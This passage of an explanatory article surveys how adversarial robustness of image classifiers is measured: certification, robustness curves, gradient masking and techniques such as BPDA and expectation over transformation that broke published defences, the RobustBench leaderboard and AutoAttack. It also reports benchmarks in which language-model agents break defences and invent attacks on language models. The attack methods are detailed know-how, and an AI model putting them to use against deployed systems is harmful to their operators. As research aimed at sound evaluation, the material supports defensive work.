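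Now suppose a second model has a certified accuracy of 50% and an accuracy under attack of 55%. The second model has the higher certified accuracy, but the first has the higher accuracy under attack, so either could have the higher robust accuracy. The reported score also depends on the denominator. A paper that leaves out the 150 misclassified images would report the first model's accuracy under attack as 600/850, or 71%, instead of 600/1,000, or 60%.

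A low certified accuracy therefore does not mean that a model is easy to attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as independent properties. A network may resist every attack even if nobody can prove that it will. A linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, but its decision boundaries may be very close to the data.

### How certification works

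Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units are positive, the network is a linear function, and its worst value in an L∞ ball is easy to find. But each unit that could be positive or negative within the ball doubles the number of cases, so thirty such units can give about a billion cases.

No known method avoids this growth in general. As Brau and colleagues explain, Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete by relating it to the satisfiability of logical formulas. ReLU units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a network can encode a formula such that some allowed input changes the network's answer exactly when the formula can be true. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. Finding the exact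 distance to the nearest error is also NP-hard, because knowing that distance would show whether an error exists within any given budget.

Practical methods give up exactness. Bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. In an invented example, a network has two inputs, both 0.5, and the L∞ budget is 0.1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, and the network gives the correct label if the first result is larger than the second. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the first unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which proves that the label cannot change.

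With a budget of 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and the proof fails. Yet the network is still robust, because the difference simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.2. The calculated limit is too low because it combines the worst values of both units, which cannot occur together. Tighter versions of the method track how the units depend on the inputs, but need more time and memory.

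Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can change only a little. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the answer is constant within an L2 distance of

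r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, r is 0.64. The method works with almost any network, but each prediction takes many runs. The researcher can only estimate the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, not with certainty.

Brau and colleagues favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores for the labels can change as the input changes. If the winning score exceeds the next one by m, the answer stays the same within an L2 distance of m/(L√2) of the input. With L = 1 and m = 0.7, that distance is about 0.49. Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network, but the designer has to build every layer to keep within the limit and train the network to score the correct label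 well above the others. Ordinary attention layers, which most language models use, have no such constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their case has six premises.

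1. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within a ball, but the answer may be wrong.
2. After deployment, nobody knows the true label of a new input, and an input that someone has already attacked can have a certificate too. The certificate therefore cannot reveal whether an attack has taken place.
3. The guarantee covers one kind of change, and the attacker may use another, such as a rotation or a change measured by a different norm.
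4. Certified distances are often so small that changes nobody would notice lie outside them.
5. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.
6. People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". The third premise can matter even when the two norms look similar. According to their conversion formula, a certified L2 distance of r protects against L∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the distance of 0.64 in the smoothing example covers L∞ changes of only about 3/255, while the usual budget is 8/255.

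They accept the objection that any certified improvement helps, even an incomplete one, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. A better reply starts from the fact that certified accuracy counts images the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for before any attack. In the invented example, there are 420 such images. No attack within the budget can change the model's label for any of them, so an attacked image with a wrong answer and a certificate can only come from the other 580.

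The first two premises therefore limit what an operator can conclude from a single certificate, but certified accuracy is still a valid lower bound on accuracy under every attack in the ball, provided the allowed changes do not alter the correct label. Cullen and colleagues suggest addressing the fifth premise by showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They support the sixth mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, and they call for research on what users of certified models expect.

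The reply does not answer the third and fourth premises. A certificate for a small norm ball offers no protection against an attacker who can leave the ball, and most of the real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues described can. Cullen and colleagues concede that certificates do establish security in the narrow case where the attacker is confined to the ball.

### From one budget to a curve

The measures so far use a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model give a wrong label. The average minimum distance to an error is the mean size of these changes over the test set, counting zero for images the model already gets wrong. This measure doesn't require choosing a budget, but it can hide large differences between images.

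The distances also give, for every ε, the share of images that need a change larger than ε before the model misclassifies them. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and never rises. The area under the curve equals the average minimum distance.

The whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size matters because which of two models is more accurate can depend on the size chosen. In an invented example, two models are each tested on ten images. Model A misclassifies one image without an attack and the other nine once the L∞ perturbation reaches 6/255. Model B misclassifies two without an attack, three more at 3/255, and the remaining five at 12/255. Model A is therefore more accurate at 4/255, but Model B is more accurate at 8/255.

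| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 90% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 90% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 50% |
| Average minimum distance | 5.4/255 | 6.9/255 |

A would be far ahead of B on a leaderboard with a budget of 4/255 and far behind on one with a budget of 8/255. The average also favours B, although A is better at every budget below 6/255. Someone choosing between them needs to know which changes an attacker can make.

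*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for 30 defended models, 20 trained on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. It used seven minimum-norm attacks, four norms and 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. For each image, it kept the smallest distance that any attack found. An attack can only overestimate the true minimum, so combining attacks brings the curve closer to the truth, though it may still be too high.

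Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so they searched for combinations that need less. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds or extends the one that improves the estimate most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They used 17 of the models to choose combinations of up to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested them on the other 13. The table gives the number of those 13 models on which the largest combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

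| | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| At the standard budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The advantage was clearest under L2, where the combination lowered estimated robust accuracy at the standard budget by 1.5 percentage points on average, and from 20.3% to 15.5% for one ImageNet model. Under L∞, AutoAttack was still better at the standard budget, by 0.2 points on average. It also used fewer queries there, at most about 7,000 per image on these models, but it gives only one point of the curve for that number of queries.

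The rankings depended heavily on the budget, so the choice of a standard budget partly determines which model ranks first. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the order follows clean accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues therefore propose ranking models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the best real model in the set. By this index, the best CIFAR-10 model under L∞ scored 87.7%, ahead of two others at 83.8% and 83.7%. At the standard budget, however, it ranked third, with 66.7% accuracy under attack compared with 67.9% and 67.8% for the other two. It was in the bottom half of the ranking under each of the other three norms.

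The index avoids choosing one budget by adding up results over a range of budgets, up to the largest at which any model in the set still succeeds. Some changes allowed within that range may be large enough to alter the correct label. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the set. For a real application, it is more useful to compare the curves over the range of changes an attacker could make.

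The curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below another model's after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model without running the rest of its queries. This shortcut is sensible, but it does not prove that the other model is more robust, since stronger attacks might lower that model's curve too. All their attacks use gradients, so a model with gradient masking can also look more robust than it is.

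### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the share of the ball on which the model gives the correct label. In symbols, for an image x with label y, it is

PR(x) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y],

where f is the model and δ is a random change drawn from the ball. If every change is equally likely, this is a share of the ball's volume. Researchers also use other kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, which makes some changes likelier than others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* presents this measure as a middle way between average and worst-case performance.

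Probabilistic robustness is easy to estimate by sampling, but it is a poor measure of resistance to deliberate attack. If one change in a million makes the model fail, 10,000 random samples have only about a 1% chance of including such a change, while an attacker with access to gradients may find one quickly. The measure is more useful for a camera with random sensor noise than for one whose images an attacker is trying to manipulate.

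*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 models, 7 datasets, 10 architectures and 13 training methods. Some methods are forms of adversarial training, while others train on random noise or on the random changes that cause the highest losses. A hybrid called AT-PR uses PGD to find adversarial examples surrounded by large regions of error, and trains on those. The benchmark measures clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and probabilistic robustness averaged over correctly classified images.

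The table gives their results, in percent, for one architecture on CIFAR-10. PR is average probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of radius 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12. The last two columns multiply PR by clean accuracy, so that an image the model misclassifies without noise counts as a failure.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
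| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Against PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

The ordinary network classifies images correctly under 97.6% of small random changes, but it misclassifies every image under AutoAttack. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar gap between the effects of random and adversarial changes.

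Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", usually by more than methods designed for it. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. But noise training kept clean accuracy higher, and its results carried over better from training images to test images. It also took 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for AT-PR.

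The last two columns of the table weaken that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not usefully robust. That is a good reason to give such images no credit, but excluding them favours models with lower clean accuracy. When they count as failures, noise training beats PGD training by about ten points at the smaller radius, and PGD training wins only when the noise is strong. Under mild random noise, PGD training loses more in clean accuracy than it gains in stability.

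A newer method also shows that the two kinds of robustness can rank models in opposite orders. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a method that generates adversarial examples by a random process and gives the most extreme ones less weight in training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had a probabilistic robustness of 80.6% at the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.0% for a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 82.4% and 82.0%, so it does not explain the reversal.

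## Why many published robustness scores were wrong

Accuracy under attack counts an input as correctly classified if the attack fails to find an adversarial example, even when one exists. A new defence can therefore raise the score by making the model more robust or by making the attack less effective, which its designers often don't notice. Two studies, published in 2018 and 2020, re-tested 22 defences whose designers had reported resistance to white-box attacks. The scores of 20 fell substantially, several of them to zero.

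One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, so a defender has to show that every possible attack fails. Marro and Lombardi proved in 2023 that the defender's task is also formally harder. Attacking a ReLU network is NP-hard, but training one to be robust is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even for a single example. An attacker has to determine whether a damaging change exists, while a trainer has to determine whether any parameters make every allowed change harmless, which puts one hard search inside another. Marro and Lombardi offer this as a reason why defences keep failing. But their theorem concerns the worst case, and the defences that failed in the two studies mostly had more ordinary problems.

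### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking was the most common problem. It also hid weaknesses in the MNIST networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several norms. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and a remedy for each.

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with sudden jumps. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying the image, and one pixel has the value 0.52. Values between 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.5, so a tiny change to the pixel leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD does not change the pixel. But a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows the pixel to rise to 0.551, which the defence rounds to 0.6. The network then receives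 a change of 0.1, about three times the budget, so the rounding has helped the attacker on this pixel.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The evaluator runs the defence normally to compute the loss, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the network, g(x) is close to x, so the evaluator treats g as if it returned its input unchanged:

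∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x).

In the example, the evaluator computes the network's gradient at 0.5 and uses it to move the pixel from 0.52. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The smooth version must be used only for the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the loss, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

Randomised defences cause a different problem. One method for ImageNet resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, with about 12,500 possible combinations. A gradient computed for one combination shows how to fool that one, but the next prediction will probably use another. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations and called a larger attack "computationally impossible". The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to draw several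 random versions t₁, …, tₖ at every step and follow their average gradient:

(1/k) · [∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))].

Sampling one defence's random choices at each step of the attack finds input changes that work for most combinations of those choices, without trying them all. For another defence, which switched off random units in the network, ten samples per step were enough.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence repeats a calculation many times. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole process is a product with one factor per repetition. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to about 600 million. Neither is much use to an attack. This happens in defences that "purify" an image by repeatedly adjusting it until it looks more like the training data.

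An evaluator can avoid differentiating through the purifier's loop by changing variables. If a smooth function h produces only images the purifier leaves unchanged, the evaluator can search over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), which doesn't involve the loop. BPDA often works here too, because a purified image is close to the original.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to all nine non-certified defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, always within the budget used in each original paper. The table shows three of the defences, each with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

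| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its true accuracy was at most 30%, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and had learned to resist only that attack.

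The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest one that an image-generating network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generated digits, which would defeat the defence if it always found the nearest digit. In practice its search is imperfect and altered those examples too, so they used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

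Of the nine defences, only the method of Mądry and colleagues and a related form of adversarial training kept roughly their reported scores. The related method's reported score was just 16% at a budget of 0.015, while the original method scored above 70% at that budget.

### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defence papers that tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they chose thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, all from three leading conferences. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. Their attacks produced lower results than originally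 reported for all thirteen.

One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the loss changes nearby. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original paper reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 attack steps, which reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

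Another defence, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores for the labels change too much, on the assumption that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. The original paper reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD tends to produce images that the network labels with unusual confidence, and attacks that look for the smallest change produce images very close to a decision boundary. Both kinds of image are easy to detect, but an attacker can create adversarial examples that avoid both extremes.

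Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation. When they also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images. The original paper had also averaged over noise, but with the standard PGD objective, which pushes the network's confidence too high.

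Several mistakes recurred across the thirteen papers. Some reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some maximised a quantity that did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. The k-Winners-Take-All paper ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps from a single starting point, although repeating an attack often lowers accuracy by ten points or more. One defence applied the function log(exp(y)) to its outputs. This function mathematically equals y, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once it was removed.

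The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues blame the way researchers applied their tools. They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one group, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr's team did not choose the papers at random, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how often defences fail in general. But the team reported every defence it had selected, and all had passed peer review, so neither testing with an adaptive attack nor acceptance at a leading conference was good evidence that a score was right.

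Poor tests remain common. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same error in privacy research, in work on defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had changed the gradients that such attacks rely on and then tested these defences with fixed attacks.

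### Warning signs

A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so a model's true accuracy can't be higher against the stronger one. Gilmer and colleagues call it a hardness inversion when a paper reports the opposite. For example, thermometer encoding's designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on a different network. The true accuracy under a white-box attack was therefore at most 67%.

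Hardness inversion can show up in several comparisons.

| Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Why the stronger one should do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | White-box | The attacker can ignore the extra knowledge |
| Targeted | Untargeted | Every targeted success is also an untargeted one |
| Small budget | Large budget | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
| One gradient step | Many steps | The attacker can correct the direction on the way |
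| Random sampling | Gradient-based search | The gradient gives extra information |

Athalye and colleagues add a test with an unlimited budget, where every attack should succeed on every image because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. One defence in the 2020 study kept some of its accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image entirely grey. Random changes, repeated a few thousand times, later brought its accuracy below 50% at the usual budget of 0.3. This worked partly because the defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the defence mislabelled it.

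These signs reveal only some bad evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in "The Odds are Odd", partly because the paper reported few figures besides its detection rates.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into a guide for people who design or review defences. The designers of a defence should try as hard as they can to break it. Among the main checks are:

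- State the threat model precisely, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the complete defence, including any step that processes the image first, with an attack adapted to it.
- Report accuracy on clean images, and release the code and the trained model.
- Plot accuracy against the budget, and extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero.
- Double the number of attack steps. If more attacks succeed, the original number was too small. At 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need up to 100 or 1,000 steps.
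- Try attacks that use no gradients, and attacks computed on a similar model. If they succeed where white-box attacks fail, suspect gradient masking.
- Remove the parts of the defence that are supposed to provide robustness and attack what is left. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.
- Report union accuracy over all the attacks, since separate figures for each attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

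Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues tested it, did not satisfy every item. Each check is useful because it would have exposed a flaw in some published evaluation, but designers may make new mistakes that the list does not cover.

Later work automated parts of the checking. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) provides six measurements that detect when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, with a fix for each kind of failure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test that modifies the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the ball, then runs the attack. If the attack finds the planted example no more often than random guessing does, its failure on the original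 model is very little evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences failed this test. Passing is weaker evidence about an attack than failing, because the planted example may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

### The cost, and whether AI can do the work

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time. According to the 2019 guide, the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. The guide also estimates that only one paper re-evaluates old defences for every ten that propose new ones. The amount of computation needed varies greatly. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million gradient computations per image, while removing log(exp(y)) took almost no computation once someone had noticed it.

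Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack program, including the standardised attacks that leaderboards use, but it does not rule out an AI system that reads a defence's code and designs an attack for it.

In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues released *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for this task. They started from 612,495 papers on a preprint server and used a simple classifier and then a language model to narrow these down to 1,652 that seemed to propose defences. From these, they picked by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the code to run even after hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working implementations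 from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clear, simple exercises for a course.

The AI system receives the defence's code, 1,000 images, a perturbation budget and, optionally, the paper. It has to return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its clean accuracy, so a program can score the result. This threshold is lenient, because an attack that halves the accuracy may be able to reduce it much further.

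| System | Real-world defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4, July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined, July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

The July figures come from the conference version of the paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues. In March, the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

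The March system worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and completed a successful PGD attack on 11. Old software caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke nearly a third of the other 35. But it never found the right fix for masked gradients, which is the part of the work that requires an adaptive attack.

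These scores are for models from the first half of 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents working without human help had invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. AI can therefore do some attack research by itself, though designing a better general attack is a different task from finding the flaw in one unfamiliar defence.

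### Training-time canaries

Even with a well-designed attack, a robustness score is an average over the test images, which can hide how weak a defence is at its weakest points. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for these points by planting mislabelled images, called canaries, in the training data. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records to see how much a model reveals about them.

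The audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference network and use it to find training images that are likely to be easy to attack.
2. Replace the label of each chosen image with the wrong label that the reference network considers most likely. The image stays the same, and no correctly labelled copy remains.
3. Train the defence as usual on the altered data, and keep only the canaries to which the new network gives the planted wrong label.
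4. Search within the budget for a change that makes the network return to the original label.

To choose the images, Jung and Szyller estimate how far an attacker could reduce the network's preference for the correct label. If m is the correct label's score minus the runner-up's, the estimate for an L∞ budget is

m − ε · ‖∇ₓm‖₁,

where the last term adds up the sizes of the gradient over all pixels. With m = 2, a gradient sum of 100 and ε = 8/255, the result is about −1.1. A negative value suggests that an allowed change could make the runner-up win. The audit uses the images with the lowest values.

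In the main experiment, they replaced the labels of 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and used a budget of 8/255. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training. "Ordinary attack success" is the percentage of correctly classified test images that an attack caused the model to misclassify, and "canaries restored" is the percentage of learned canaries that returned to their original label.

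| Defence | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD | 51.3 | 36.8 | 67.4 | 91.1 |
| MART | 52.7 | 35.5 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 38.7 | 98.0 | 64.3 |

The three defences differ by less than three points in robust accuracy, but by 27 points in the share of canaries restored. For the PGD-trained network, half the usual budget restored 61% of the learned canaries. Moving the canaries closer to the boundary and retraining raised the share restored for TRADES from 64.3% to 73.8% after two rounds.

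Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, the average certified L2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With a bound-propagation method, the average certified L∞ distance was about 12/255 for ordinary images and 2/255 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had no certified distance. No attack succeeded within a certified distance, so the audit found no false certificate.

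Jung and Szyller interpret the high recovery rates as weaknesses that standard tests miss, but the comparison is less clear than that. An ordinary attack moves the network's prediction away from a correct label, while the recovery attack moves it away from a wrong one. Images similar to the canary still have correct labels, so a network that has learned the class well may label the canary correctly after a small change. The choice of vulnerable images also explains only part of the gap. When Jung and Szyller picked images at random and gave them the runner-up label, the PGD-trained network learned only 13.4% of the canaries, but the attack restored 85.1% of those.

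The audit is evidence that defences with similar scores can behave differently. It is weaker evidence that ordinary images are more vulnerable than the scores suggest. It is also a poor test for gradient masking, because the recovery attack on the three empirical defences is 20 steps of PGD from a single starting point, and a successful change is not guaranteed to exist for a canary, as it was for the planted examples of the 2022 test. If few canaries return to their original labels, the defence may be robust there, or the attack may again have missed a change that exists.

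## RobustBench and the case for a shared test

Most of the scores that later collapsed came from attacks that a defence's own designers had chosen, adjusted and run. Even accurate scores of this kind are hard to compare, because a five-point difference may come from the attacks, the budget, the network's size or the training data rather than the defence. A shared test uses the same images, budget and attacks for every model, and people other than the designers run it. If the models are also public, anyone can test them with a new attack and correct a score that is too high.

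*RobustBench* describes earlier projects that partly served as a shared test. Competitions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, compared defences in 2017 and 2018, but they closed at a deadline and so recorded only the best methods at the time. The RobustML website listed published claims beside outside attempts to refute them, but it ran no attacks of its own, and too few people sent in results. DEEPSEC tested many attacks on many defences but reported the average over the attacks, although an attacker would use whichever one works.

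### Rules and entries

Eight researchers released RobustBench in 2020 and published it at NeurIPS in 2021. It has four leaderboards for attacks, all white-box. The table gives the number of entries in the 2021 paper and the number of robust models Bunzel counted in July 2026 (*VanillaBench*, 2026). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Entries, 2021 | Robust models, 2026 |
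|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 63 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 6 | 30 |

Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions, which imitate natural changes to images. The score is an average over the types and severities of corruption, because nobody chooses these changes to fool the model.

The attack leaderboards report only upper estimates of robust accuracy. The designers left out certified accuracy because it is often far too low, especially for models whose training did not prepare them for certification. They also excluded three kinds of model:

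- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, for instance because they round their inputs. The alternatives to gradient-based attacks are either weaker or have to be adapted to each defence.
- **Models with random outputs.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging over it does not always help enough. It also changes what robust accuracy means, since the model may be right about an image on one run and wrong on the next.
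- **Models that run an optimisation loop while classifying an image**, as many purifiers do. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive, so an evaluator usually needs losses designed by hand.

These exclusions closely match the three sources of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified in 2018. The designers concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and promise to lift them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded models.

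A new entry needs a public paper and a trained model, which can stay private. The maintainers test the model themselves. They may temporarily list a score without the model, but they mark it as unverified.

With the designers' permission, many of the models go into a public collection called the Model Zoo, which held more than 80 by 2021. A researcher can load any of them with two lines of code. Before the collection existed, people usually tested new L∞ attacks on the same two defences, and some attacks may have become too specialised to those. The collection also makes it easy to compare models in other ways. For example, most of the L∞ models were underconfident. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network.

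### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench tests every entry on its attack leaderboards with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and designed it to work without adjustment. They blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the usual loss function. Whoever runs PGD has to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes the model look more robust than it is.

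Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget, which is 16/255 for a budget of 8/255.
2. Check progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Halve it also if the previous check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
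4. After halving, return to the best point found so far and continue from there.

The large early steps explore the ball, and the small later ones search around the best point.

The usual loss can stop giving a usable gradient when a network is extremely confident. Suppose a network's scores for "cat", "dog" and "bird" are 10, 6 and 2, and the image shows a cat. The network converts these scores into a probability of about 98% for "cat", and the gradient is usable. If a designer multiplies every score by 100, the network still gives the same label to every image. But the probability of "dog" is now so small that 32-bit arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

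Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores before their conversion into probabilities:

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

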